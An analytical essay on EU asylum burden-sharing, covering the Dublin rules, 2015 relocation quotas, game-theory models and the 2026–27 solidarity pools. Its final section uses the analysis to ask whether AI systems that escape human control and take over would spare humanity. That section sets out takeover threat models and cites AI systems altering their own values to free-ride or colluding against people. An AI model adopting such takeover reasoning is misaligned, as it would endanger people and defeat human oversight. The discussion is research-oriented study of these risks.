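European governments first divided responsibility for asylum claims in the Dublin Convention of 1990, which the Dublin Regulation later replaced. The Dublin rules make one state responsible for each claim and set out ranked criteria for identifying it. Having close family in a member state is near the top, and holding a visa also counts. Most people who cross the border irregularly have neither, so responsibility usually falls on the country where they first entered the EU. If they apply for asylum in another member state, that state can ask the first country to take them back.

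On paper this burdens Greece, Italy, Spain, Malta and Cyprus, but many people avoid registering there, or register and then leave. *Humanitarian protection as a European public good* (Lutz, Kaufmann and Stünzi, 2020) cites 13,205 asylum applications in Greece in 2015, when about 857,000 people arrived there by sea. Italy received 83,540 applications, Sweden 162,450 and Germany 476,510.

The political scientist Florian Trauner calls this a trap because applying the rule overburdens southern states and ignoring it overburdens northern ones. Countries that receive few refugees either way have little reason to change the rule.

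The rule can also reward a country of first entry for treating people badly. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Belgium had violated an Afghan man's rights by sending him back to Greece, where asylum seekers faced squalid detention and homelessness. Other governments then largely stopped returning people to Greece for several years.

### The relocation decisions of 2015

In September 2015 the Council adopted two decisions to relocate asylum applicants, which means moving them to another member state to have their claims examined. The first covered 40,000 people in Italy and Greece, and governments had offered their shares voluntarily. The second added 120,000 people and gave each state a quota. It passed although Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it.

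The combined target of 160,000 included 54,000 places for relocating people from Hungary, whose government refused to be a beneficiary. The Council later let members use those places to admit Syrians from Turkey. Asylum seekers were eligible only if claims from their nationality succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time across the EU, which excluded most Afghans. A state received €6,000 from the EU budget for each person it took.

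States relocated about 34,700 people, 22,000 from Greece and 12,700 from Italy. That was 22 per cent of the target, or about a third of the places if Hungary's are excluded. The European Commission, the EU's executive, argued that the scheme had moved nearly all the eligible people who registered for it. Candidates did become scarce, because arrivals in Greece fell steeply after March 2016 and the scheme did not cover people who landed after the EU's deal with Turkey. But slow procedures probably reduced their number too, since people who wait months for a country they did not choose may leave on their own.

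Hungary and Poland took nobody, and Czechia took 12. Hungary and Slovakia asked the Court of Justice to annul the second decision. The Court dismissed their cases in September 2017, confirming that a majority of states could bind the others in an emergency. In April 2020 it ruled that Poland, Hungary and Czechia had broken EU law. It rejected their argument that public safety justified the refusal, because they had not shown a danger in individual cases.

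By then the scheme had been over for more than two years, and the three governments paid no fine. The Court can usually fine a government only in a second case, after the government has ignored a first judgment. It did this in June 2024, when it fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million for each day of further delay, in a dispute about access to asylum procedures. The Commission has deducted the money from EU payments to Hungary. The Court can therefore make refusal expensive, but a two-year relocation scheme ends before the Court can impose a fine.

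### Why relocation fell short

Thielemann (2017), in *Why refugee burden-sharing initiatives fail*, uses public-goods theory to explain the EU's difficulties. The shared benefit is internal security, which a sudden mass arrival can threaten, and governments free-ride on it or shift refugees elsewhere. The phrase "symbolic solidarity" in his subtitle fits a scheme in which governments publicly commit to sharing and then move few people.

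Thielemann also uses the theory to explain why some countries accept far more than their share. Germany's decision to admit Syrians in 2015 was a policy choice that its location does not explain. A large state with much to lose from disorder in Europe may find it worthwhile to act even if others free-ride, like the large ally in Olson and Zeckhauser's model. Thielemann thinks the EU can and should strengthen its burden-sharing instruments.

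Lutz and colleagues doubt that getting governments to comply would be enough, because refugees also make choices. They build a game with three players: a country of first entry (E), a preferred destination (D) and a refugee.

The first step describes the states. A state that hosts r refugees while the other state hosts s gets

V = αr − ψr² + λs − pr.

Here α is the benefit a state gets from each refugee it hosts, λ is the benefit it gets from each refugee the other state hosts, and p is the cost of hosting one refugee. The term ψr² makes each additional refugee less welcome than the last. The model assumes that λ is larger than α, so a state would prefer that the other state host a refugee, even before counting the cost.

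The second step describes the refugee, who expects an income of w in country E and of εv in country D. The number ε is higher for someone who has relatives in D or speaks its language. Moving costs k, and there is a probability θ (theta) that D manages to send the refugee back. Moving on is better than staying if

(1 − θ)εv + θw − k > w,

which simplifies to

(1 − θ)(εv − w) > k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refugee expects benefits worth 10,000 in country E and 20,000 in country D, and that the journey from E to D costs 1,000. The refugee gains by moving unless the chance of being sent back is at least 90 per cent. In practice, most requests to return someone under the Dublin rules never lead to a transfer.

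In the third step the players choose in turn. E either registers the refugee or "waves them through". The refugee then stays in E or moves on to D, which either accepts the claim or tries to send the refugee back. A transfer is harder without a record of first entry, so suppose it succeeds 20 per cent of the time if E has registered the refugee and 10 per cent if it has not. As in earlier examples, each state values the refugee's safety at 1,000, and protection costs 6,000. For simplicity, this sets α equal to λ and leaves out ψ. Attempting a transfer adds 300 to the cost for whichever state ends up responsible.

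| What happens | Country E | Country D | Refugee's expected income, less travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee stays in E | −5,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Refugee moves, D accepts | 1,000 | −5,000 | 19,000 |
| E registers, refugee moves, D attempts a transfer | −260 | −4,040 | 17,000 |
| E does not register, refugee moves, D attempts a transfer | 370 | −4,670 | 18,000 |

D moves last and does better by attempting a transfer than by accepting, whether or not E has registered the refugee. The refugee does better by moving on, even knowing that D will try to send them back. E can foresee both choices and gains 630 by not registering the refugee. So nobody accepts the arrangement the Dublin rules prescribe.

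One of the two states must eventually examine the claim, so failure in this model causes waste and disorder more than a lack of protection. Together the states lose 4,300, compared with 4,000 if the refugee had stayed, and the refugee pays for an irregular journey.

Suppose the EU forces E to register everyone. E loses 630, D gains 630, and the refugee still moves on. Something similar happened after 2015, when EU staff helped Italy and Greece register arrivals at centres called hotspots. Registration rose substantially, but according to Lutz and colleagues this did not reduce onward movement or asylum applications in the north.

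Relocation quotas have the same weakness, since people can leave the country that officials send them to. The model's makers cite Swiss research in which refugees did much better when officials placed them in a region whose language they knew. They conclude that fixed quotas that go against refugees' basic interests will fail, and mention proposals to let refugees choose their country while governments share the cost. The EU has since let Ukrainians choose, although governments had other reasons to welcome them.

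The model takes an extreme case in which everyone arrives in one country and prefers the other. Real refugees differ, and an elderly person, for example, may not risk another irregular journey. Refugees' preferences also cannot explain why Hungary offered no places, or why Poland pledged 100 and then took nobody. Thielemann's account explains those refusals better, while the three-player model explains why relocation would have been difficult even if governments had been willing.

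### A duty with a choice of how to meet it

The EU's current rules, the Pact on Migration and Asylum, have applied since 12 June 2026. They keep the first-entry principle, but a country is now normally responsible for 20 months after someone crosses its border irregularly, up from 12. In return, other members must help countries that the Commission finds are under "migratory pressure".

EU states share responsibility for refugees through an annual solidarity pool. The Commission has to propose at least 30,000 relocations or €600 million for each year, which works out at €20,000 per person. Each state's "fair share" of the pool depends half on its population and half on its national income. Denmark does not take part.

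A government can meet its share by relocating people, paying, sending staff and equipment, or combining these, and the law counts them as equal in value. The Dutch government had made clear that it would accept no new asylum seekers under the scheme, and Agence Europe's *Annual solidarity pool under ‘Pact’* reports that it offered €21.9 million instead. Under the 2015 rules, it would have had to take people or break the law.

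For 2026, ministers reduced the pool to 21,000 relocations or €420 million, because the rules would apply for only about 55 per cent of the year. The pool was still 70 per cent of the annual minimum, and the Council explained that more people arrive in the second half of the year. The four beneficiaries were Greece, Italy, Spain and Cyprus. *UE reduce relocările de migranți pentru 2026*, by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reports that Spain's interior minister objected that the solidarity quota could not become haggling over figures. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the decision, and Spain, Cyprus, Latvia and Portugal abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision on the establishment of the Annual Solidarity Pool* (2025).

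The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2642* (2025) lists what each government promised for 2026. Germany, with a share of 21.7 per cent, pledged 4,555 places, and France, with 16 per cent, pledged 3,361. Romania, Bulgaria, Lithuania, Luxembourg and Malta pledged 962 between them, which brings the total to 8,878. Belgium, Sweden, Ireland and several others offered only money. The entries for Hungary and Slovakia read "no pledge".

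### People who have already moved on

Governments could fulfil even the 8,878 pledged places without moving anyone. A government can agree with a beneficiary country to take responsibility for applicants who are already on its own territory but whose claims the beneficiary should have examined under the first-entry rule. EU officials call this a responsibility offset. For 2026 the Council let governments count people who had moved on between July 2024 and June 2025, before the new rules applied.

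Germany, for example, agreed not to send certain asylum seekers back to Greece, and in exchange it did not have to take in people from Greece. Nina Gregori, who heads the EU's asylum agency, said that contributing states had used such offsets for Spain, Italy and Greece, so nobody was relocated from those countries during the first phase. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported her remarks in *ميثاق الهجرة للاتحاد الأوروبي*.

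We can use the three-player model to estimate how much an offset is worth. Suppose Germany gives up its attempts to return 1,000 people to Greece. If one attempt in ten would have succeeded, Greece avoids 100 returns, but Germany gets credit for 1,000 people. The easier it is for refugees to move on to another country and stay there, the more such an offset overstates the help to the country they left.

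Offsets have some advantages. Applicants can have their claims heard in the country they chose without fearing a transfer, so they have less reason to disappear. Refugees who chose their country are also less likely to leave it than refugees whom officials sent there. And Greece is freed from a legal liability that other governments might one day have enforced more effectively. But offsets don't make room in crowded Greek reception centres, because the people they cover have already left Greece.

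### What governments delivered

When the rules took effect, Euronews' *How EU countries watered down plans to relocate asylum seekers* (2026) reported that member states would relocate fewer than 9,000 people that year. By November the forecast had fallen to 1,283, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026).

Antena 3's *Câți migranți a primit România prin Pactul Uniunii Europene pentru migrație* reports that by 24 November governments had moved 562 people, all from Cyprus, to Lithuania, Romania, Bulgaria and France. More flights from Cyprus would bring the total to 1,283 by the end of the year, including 253 people for Romania. In early December the total was 715, and Malta had also received some. Germany had made the largest pledge but had taken no one from Cyprus.

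The expected total is about 14 per cent of the pledged places and 6 per cent of the pool's reference number. About 669,000 people applied for asylum in the EU in 2025. The much-criticised 2015 scheme relocated about 1,400 people a month over roughly two years, while the new one is relocating about 190. More people were arriving in 2015, but the older scheme also relocated several times as many people per asylum application.

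Relocations are only part of what governments owe, and offsets and payments may be running closer to plan. The number of people relocated is therefore a poor measure of the pool as a whole, though it fairly measures how willing states are to take people in from one another.

### The agreement for 2027

Home affairs ministers reached a political agreement on the next pool on 3 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Pact on migration and asylum* (2026). The pool's reference size is 30,000 relocations or €600 million, and Greece, Italy, Spain and Cyprus are again the beneficiaries. In early December the Council had not yet formally adopted the pool. The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* reported that the Council expected to do so later that month, once translators had finished the legal texts.

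According to UA.News' *Cyprus to relocate more asylum seekers to Europe in 2027*, Germany pledged 5,000 places, France 4,753, Romania 949, Malta 20 and Bulgaria 10. The table compares the two pools, and its last row converts pledged places into money at the pool's rate of €20,000 each. The figures for both years exclude the beneficiaries, which do not have to deliver their own contributions.

| | 2026 (from 12 June) | 2027 |
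|---|---|---|
| Reference size | 21,000 people or €420 million | 30,000 people or €600 million |
| States pledging places or offsets | 7 | 5 |
| Places or offsets pledged | 8,878 | 10,732 |
| Money pledged | about €75 million | about €139 million |
| Staff, equipment and other support | €1.6 million | €17.8 million |
| All pledges as a share of the pool | 60% | 62% |

Most of the missing two-fifths results from the rules themselves rather than from governments breaking them. The four beneficiaries hold about a quarter of the shares, and no other state takes on their part. States that the Commission considers to be in a "significant migratory situation" can ask for a deduction, and nobody replaces their contributions either. A pool of 30,000 could therefore never have produced 30,000 relocations, even if every government had chosen to take people. The refusal of Hungary and Slovakia reduced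 the 2026 pool by only 2.6 per cent.

For 2027 Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia and Poland received full deductions. Bulgaria asked for a partial one and cut its pledge from 214 people to ten. According to *Ευρωπαϊκή στήριξη στην Ελλάδα για τη μετανάστευση*, on the Greek site myportal.gr, the Commission had weighed the pressure on these countries over the previous five years, mainly from hosting Ukrainians, asylum applications and arrivals through the Western Balkans. The case is strong for Czechia and Poland, which host far more Ukrainians per resident than most members do. But crediting them leaves less help for Cyprus, and richer countries with few Ukrainians do not make up the difference.

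### Does free choice keep states in, or let them off?

Letting governments choose how to contribute seems to have kept them in the scheme. Hungary and Slovakia, which fought the 2015 quotas in court and pledged nothing for 2026, have both promised to contribute in 2027. Mediafax's *România, printre țările care pot primi sprijin european pentru migrație* puts Hungary's offer at €9.9 million and Slovakia's at €5.9 million, mostly as specialist staff, equipment and technical support. Every member without a full deduction has now promised something, apart from the beneficiaries and Denmark. *Brunner, AB'de 5 ülkenin sığınmacı taahhüdüne rağmen mekanizmanın işlediğini savundu* reports that Magnus Brunner, the EU's migration commissioner, calls the system mandatory but flexible and says all members are following the rules.

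Flexibility may not be the only explanation. Hungary's government changed between the two pledges, and Viktor Orbán was still in power for the first, according to ABC Color's *La UE acuerda 30.000 reubicaciones de migrantes y 600 millones en ayudas* (2026). Fear of a fine is a less likely explanation, because the Commission had not penalised either country for refusing.

Meanwhile, places and offsets fell from about 70 per cent of the value of all pledges for 2026 to about 58 per cent for 2027. Lithuania and Luxembourg, two of the seven countries that had pledged to take people, no longer offer to. Brunner could not say how many applicants would move in 2027. He argued that the need for relocation falls as fewer people arrive, and said irregular crossings had dropped by more than half in two years. His argument may hold for Italy or Greece, but Cyprus, also a frontline state, turned down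 the money on offer because it preferred relocations.

Money can protect refugees as well as offering them a place can, if a government spends it on decent housing and faster decisions. But contributions to the pool may also pay for stronger border management in the beneficiary countries, according to Star.gr's *ΕΕ Μετανάστευση*, and for some projects connected with countries outside the EU, according to Libnanews' *Asile*. A state can therefore meet its duty of solidarity by paying for measures that keep refugees out of Europe, which would shift the burden to countries elsewhere.

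The price of €20,000 per person probably explains much of the pattern. A government will pay instead of hosting someone if it expects hosting to cost more than that or to lose it too many votes. Schubert and Alsharif's figures put Germany's spending at about $17,900 a year per refugee, so in a country with similar costs, hosting someone who needs two years of support costs more than paying. This fits the choices of the Netherlands, Sweden and Belgium. Romania's costs are presumably lower, and by offering 949 places it avoids paying about €19 million. It may also expect some of those people to move on. Germany and France can pledge thousands of places because an offset lets them meet the pledge with people who are already there.

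Raising the payment from €20,000 to, say, €60,000 per person would make relocation the cheaper option for more governments. It would also triple what Hungary and Slovakia save by pledging nothing, so the Commission would need to be more willing than it has been to sue governments that refuse.

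## What does the case suggest about many AI systems that each care a little about people?

Governments care a little about refugees and could protect far more of them than they do. Some researchers think humanity may one day depend on similar concern from AI systems. If those systems become much more capable than people and escape human control, our survival might depend on whether they would give up anything to keep us alive. Here, an AI system "cares" about people if it would give up something for their safety, whether or not it feels anything.

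The hope is that a little care would be enough because keeping people alive would take very few resources. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), guessed that an AI system could gain only between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains why the gain might be so small. An AI economy growing as fast as it could would probably make the Earth uninhabitable, for instance by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive through this would probably slow its growth by less than a month, and AI systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Preserving the Earth itself would mean giving up more, though probably still less than a billionth.

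### Would AI systems care in the right way?

Christiano made his case in an online exchange with Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, and Christiano thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on giving weaker creatures what they want. He saw no good reason to be confident that AI systems would care a million times less. Developers train them on human writing and reward them for treating people well, and a preference this small uses so few resources that competition would hardly eliminate it. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

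Christiano called this preference "kindness". Soares preferred "pseudokindness", because he thought an AI system could satisfy people's preferences in many ways that would leave them dead or ruined. For example, it might grant every wish, and only the people who wished most carefully would survive. He also doubted that people have the preference Christiano described. He guessed that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

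Christiano replied that most people who try to help a creature and find that it hates the help try something else. He thinks an AI system needs only ordinary respect for what people say they want, not a deep theory of human values, to avoid doing something they would consider as bad as murder. Soares moved slightly towards thinking that an AI system might keep existing people alive but warp them.

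Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky develop the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI system's preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI system that wanted to preserve people might likewise alter us. It might also keep everyone under the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms.

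Yudkowsky has also argued that an AI system would not spare people merely because doing so required little of it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he calculates that a system that had enclosed the Sun in solar collectors would give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Christiano could accept all of this, since his argument relies on the system wanting to spare people, and Yudkowsky agrees that a system that wanted to could easily give up the sunlight.

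They disagree mainly about how likely training is to produce the right preference by accident. Refugee policy isn't evidence about that, but it offers some support for Soares's worry about how people would be treated under a weak preference. Hong Kong's government kept Vietnamese refugees alive behind barbed wire, and many refugees elsewhere have spent years in closed camps. Governments treated them this way even though the refugees were also human and could say what they wanted.

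### Systems that care but fail to coordinate

Christiano also described how people could die even if he was right about kindness. One route he listed in the exchange was that AI systems could care a bit about people but fail to coordinate to avoid killing them. Elsewhere he named conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. AI systems as a group gain almost nothing in the long run by growing a few days faster, but a single system that gets a few days ahead of its rivals may end up with a much larger share.

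A simple example shows how much this can increase what a system gives up by holding back. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources and each doubles them every month until nothing is left to claim. Growing at full speed makes the Earth uninhabitable, and a system can avoid its share of the damage by waiting a month.

| | System A's final share | System B's final share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
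| Both wait | 1/2 | 1/2 | Survive |
| Only A waits | 1/3 | 2/3 | Die |
| Neither waits | 1/2 | 1/2 | Die |

If both systems wait, each loses only the value of a month, which it would hardly notice. But if A waits while B races, A loses a third of the share it would have had by racing, and people die anyway. If B waits, A can raise its share from a half to two-thirds by racing. A system that would give up only a millionth of its resources for people therefore races whatever the other does, although both systems would prefer that both waited. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with a larger loss for a player that cooperates alone.

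Redwood Research also lists a race of this kind among the reasons that small motives might not be enough, along with AI systems being too impatient to accept a month's delay, or never getting around to something they care about so little. It estimates a chance of perhaps 85 per cent that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, including motives that come from others who might compensate them for doing so. It gives such a motive about a 20 per cent chance of failing for one of these reasons, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and suffices. Because people could also be killed during the takeover itself, it still expects about half of all people to die if AI systems take over, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

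These are rough guesses. One reader of the notes found the reasoning sensible but put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, mostly from possible trade with aliens and only about 1 per cent from preferences acquired in training. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back instead of dying passively as industry spread. If so, sparing people would require more than a short delay, because the AI systems would also have to defend themselves without killing their opponents.

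Soares did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. In that case there would be no other system to free-ride on, and people's survival would depend entirely on that system's goals. The comparison with refugees applies only if power stays divided among several systems for some time.

### Moral public goods

The closest existing theory is in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world. A moral public good, a term from Christiano, is something that many people want for moral reasons even if they gain nothing from it personally, such as an end to factory farming. Forethought asks how well people with vast resources would use them in the long run, not whether AI systems will care about people, but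 its mathematics applies to any group whose members share a weak preference.

In its opening example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations, which everybody values, but only a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves. Acting alone, each chooses the simulations. If they all agree to build happy civilisations, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off.

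These people value each extra galaxy as much as the last. Forethought also considers people who value each extra unit less than the one before. It compares how much they spend on the shared good when one person owns everything, when many people own equal parts and act separately, and when many people coordinate. For the main family of preferences it examines, spending on the shared good is highest when many people coordinate, lower when one person owns everything, and lowest when many people act separately.

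We can see the size of the differences by choosing one member of that family. Let each person try to maximise

√(own spending) + k√(shared good),

where k measures concern. If N people hold total resources B between them, Forethought's conditions give these amounts for the shared good:

- one owner: k²B/(1 + k²)
- N people acting separately: k²B/(N + k²)
- N people coordinating: Nk²B/(1 + Nk²)

With k = 0.01 and N = 10,000, a single owner spends about one part in ten thousand of total wealth on the shared good. If the same wealth is split among ten thousand owners, they spend one part in a hundred million when they act separately and half when they coordinate. The single owner spends more than the separate owners do because a richer owner's private wants are closer to being met. So dividing power among many AI systems that can't coordinate could leave less for people than giving it all to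 one system with the same weak concern.

Forethought notes an exception. Some people seem to give a fixed share of their resources whatever it buys, so neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth among them affects the total they give. An AI system would behave like this if it set aside a billionth of its resources for people, regardless of what other systems gave. If every system did so, the total would be a billionth of their combined resources, however many systems there were.

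### When would the total be enough?

The logarithmic example used earlier for states can be adapted to AI systems. There, each new state brought its own wealth, so adding states left total protection almost unchanged. Here the total resources W are fixed and n systems divide them equally. Putting W/n in place of each state's wealth gives a total of

G = aW/(n + a),

which is close to aW/n when the concern a is small. If keeping people safe costs C, they are safe only when aW/n is at least C, or in other words when

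n ≤ aW/C.

Suppose keeping people safe takes a billionth of all resources (W), near the top of Redwood Research's range, and each system's concern for people is a millionth. The amounts below are in parts per billion of W, so people need at least 1 to be safe.

| Number of systems | Total if each decides for itself | Total if they decide jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
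| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

With a hundred systems deciding separately, people get ten times what they need. With ten thousand, they get a tenth of what they need, although the systems' concern and combined wealth are the same. If the ten thousand decided jointly, they would provide a thousand times what people need. So unless the systems can decide jointly, their number matters as much as the strength of their concern.

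Sparing people may also take much more than a billionth of the available resources. In the race between two systems, waiting alone used up a third of a system's own resources. A system with a concern of a millionth, or even a hundredth, would not give up that much. Coordination helps there because it stops systems from relying on each other and brings the resources needed to spare people back down.

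The logarithmic form favors Christiano's side in one respect, because it makes the first unit of protection so valuable that a system that cares at all always provides something when nobody else does. *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, objects that caring slightly need not mean giving up a slight share of one's resources. If a system values each extra galaxy as much as the last, and values a galaxy more than it values humanity, it will take the galaxy even when it already has a billion others. On that view, the system's choice depends on how much it values people compared with what it could do with C, and not on the size of W.

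A reply in the same discussion points out that people don't always reason this way, because even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. They treat not killing differently from bringing about a good outcome, just as states treat non-refoulement differently from burden-sharing. Whether AI systems would do the same depends on how developers train them, and we can't learn that from either model.

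### Could AI systems agree to share the cost?

A contract under which each system contributes only if enough others do may not solve the problem. Forethought was at first optimistic about such contracts but later changed its mind. If the contract requires everyone to sign, a single refusal or misjudgement makes it fail. If it requires only nine in ten, each system hopes that enough others will sign without it.

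A calculation based on Forethought's model shows how strong that temptation can be. Suppose 10,000 systems each value a unit spent on people a thousandth as much as a unit spent on themselves. If at least 9,000 sign, each signatory contributes 1 unit, and 9,000 units go to protecting people, since the model assumes that extra contributions are wasted. That protection is worth 9 units to each system, so a system whose signature is decisive gains 8 after subtracting its own contribution.

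Now suppose each of the others signs with 90 per cent probability. The chance that one more signature is decisive is about 1.3 per cent, and the chance that enough others have signed is about 50 per cent. On average, signing therefore gains the system about 0.11 and loses it about 0.5, so it does better by refusing. Every other system can make the same calculation, so the contract fails.

AI systems could also free-ride in a way that governments can't. Forethought suggests that someone who expects to be asked to contribute to a shared good could alter their own mind to stop caring about it. Whoever designed the contract would then leave them out, without their contributing anything. If everyone did this, nobody would care about the good any more. Forethought concludes that a government with the power to tax is the most reliable way to pay for moral public goods. But the European Union's experience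 suggests that even a body with courts and a budget can struggle to make reluctant members contribute as intended.

Copies of the same AI system may find it easier to cooperate. Forethought discusses the idea, part of a theory called evidential cooperation in large worlds, that an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If a thousand copies of one model face the same decision, each can reasonably expect the others to decide as it does, so a copy that free-rides should expect that nobody will contribute. If they reason this way, they would behave more like one system than a thousand, and the n in the formula would be closer to the number of different kinds of AI system than to the number of copies running.

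Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in public-goods games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave each model 100 points in a group of four. It could keep the points or put them into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. If everyone contributed, each finished with 200 points. But a model's own contribution returned only 50 points to it, so it finished with 50 more points by keeping its 100, whatever the others did.

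OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials, while o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed in 20 per cent. Prompting GPT-4o to reason through five or six steps cut its cooperation roughly in half. When models played repeatedly, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total. Li and Shirado compare these results with research showing that people tend to be more generous when they decide quickly.

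In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a model could spend some of its own resources to reward or punish others. Some ordinary language models built up and sustained high levels of cooperation, but the o1 reasoning models struggled to cooperate even though sanctions were available. This is some evidence against the idea that better reasoning alone will lead AI systems to cooperate.

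In both experiments the models shared points with one another, and the outcome affected nobody outside the group. A model that keeps its points may be treating the game as a puzzle with a correct answer, since textbooks present this as the rational choice. The experiments tested models that developers have since replaced, and did not let them sign binding agreements or inspect each other's code. AI systems that cooperate well with each other could also cooperate against people, so higher scores in these games would not necessarily be reassuring.

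### Where the comparison holds

People could depend on one AI system much as refugees depend on one large donor. In the case with ten thousand systems, people got a tenth of what they needed. If one of those systems has a hundred times the usual concern, it will provide ten parts per billion by itself, which is more than enough, and the other 9,999 will give nothing. People would then be safe for as long as that system kept its resources and its values. If it lost either, the total would fall back to about a tenth of what people need. UNHCR's income fell sharply when its largest donor cut back, even though it still had other donors.

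The sceptics partly agree with the model, in which people can be better off with a few AI systems that care a good deal than with many that each care slightly. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a thousand AI systems with slightly different strange goals are no safer than one. But it says that if developers could make one system in ten good, the good ones might strike a deal for people and win them a share of the universe. It also argues that developers are nowhere near able to do this.

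States have been better at restraint than at generosity, and AI systems might likewise refuse to kill people but decline to devote many resources to them. But governments avoid the duty of non-refoulement by preventing refugees from arriving, and an AI system could similarly avoid its own rule against killing. It might never attack anyone, but build factories whose waste heat makes farming impossible, and leave it to other systems to feed people. Redwood Research notes that a system with only a very small motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Either would meet a duty to keep people alive with the fewest resources, as closed camps often do for governments.

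Refugees also have little to bargain with, and people might have even less. A common reply is that AI systems would gain by trading with us, because under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* answers that the law assumes both parties go on existing. The law does not show that people could make anything with Earth's sunlight that is worth more to an AI system than the sunlight itself. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares makes the related point that horses survived the arrival of cars because some people like having them around.

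Frontline states have more leverage than the refugees they host. Macedonia could threaten NATO, and Turkey could threaten to let people travel on to Europe, but both governments bargained mainly for themselves. People would have similar leverage while AI systems depended on them for electricity, chips and repairs, but would lose it as that dependence ended. Distant states paid for refugees because doing so brought them benefits on other issues. Once people had lost their leverage, such benefits would have to come from someone else, such as other AI systems that wanted people kept alive.

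### Where it breaks down

Protecting people may take a much smaller share of AI systems' resources than protecting refugees takes of states' resources. UNHCR's budget request for 2026 was less than a ten-thousandth of world output, and host countries spend a good deal more on top of that. If protecting every refugee cost only a billionth of world output, a little over $100,000 a year, some government or charity would probably pay for it alone, and free-riding would hardly matter.

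States leave UNHCR badly short of money, even though its whole budget is small compared with their incomes. Protection is more likely when it takes few resources, but someone still has to decide that it is worth the trouble. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations are bad at very small tasks unrelated to their main work, because organising such a task takes more effort than doing it. AI systems engaged in a vast industrial expansion might be better at these tasks, since they would already be managing many small constraints.

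Protecting refugees and keeping the Earth habitable also differ in how many parties must take part. One willing state is enough to protect a refugee, as Lutz and colleagues pointed out when they contrasted refugees with climate change. Habitability is more like the climate case, because a single AI system that expands without restraint could ruin the Earth for everyone. A caring system would then have to restrain the others, pay them to hold back, or build shelters. In that respect the refugee case makes protection look too easy, because Chad can shelter people from Darfur without any distant state's consent.

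Refugees also have advantages that people might lack when dealing with AI systems. Officials who decide on asylum can imagine being refugees themselves, and refugees often have relatives and sympathisers who vote. Europe's treatment of Ukrainians suggests that resemblance and shared enemies increase generosity considerably. AI systems are not human and would have no voters to answer to, but they do learn from human writing. That might give them something like human sympathy, or a copy that behaves differently under pressure. Having no voters could also help, since fear of losing elections has probably made some governments less generous.

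Lastly, competition could remove concern for people among AI systems, which it rarely does among states. A generous government may lose an election, but its country still exists. AI systems may copy themselves or build successors, and those that spend less on people may multiply faster. Suppose half of all systems care about people, and caring makes them grow 1 per cent less in each generation than the rest. The caring systems would make up about 27 per cent of the total after 100 generations and less than 1 per cent after 500.

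If caring sets a system back by a billionth instead of 1 per cent, 500 generations of competition would change almost nothing, as Christiano's argument implies. Competition is therefore a serious threat mainly when care slows a system down in a race. The caring systems would then need to reach an agreement while still numerous enough to enforce it.
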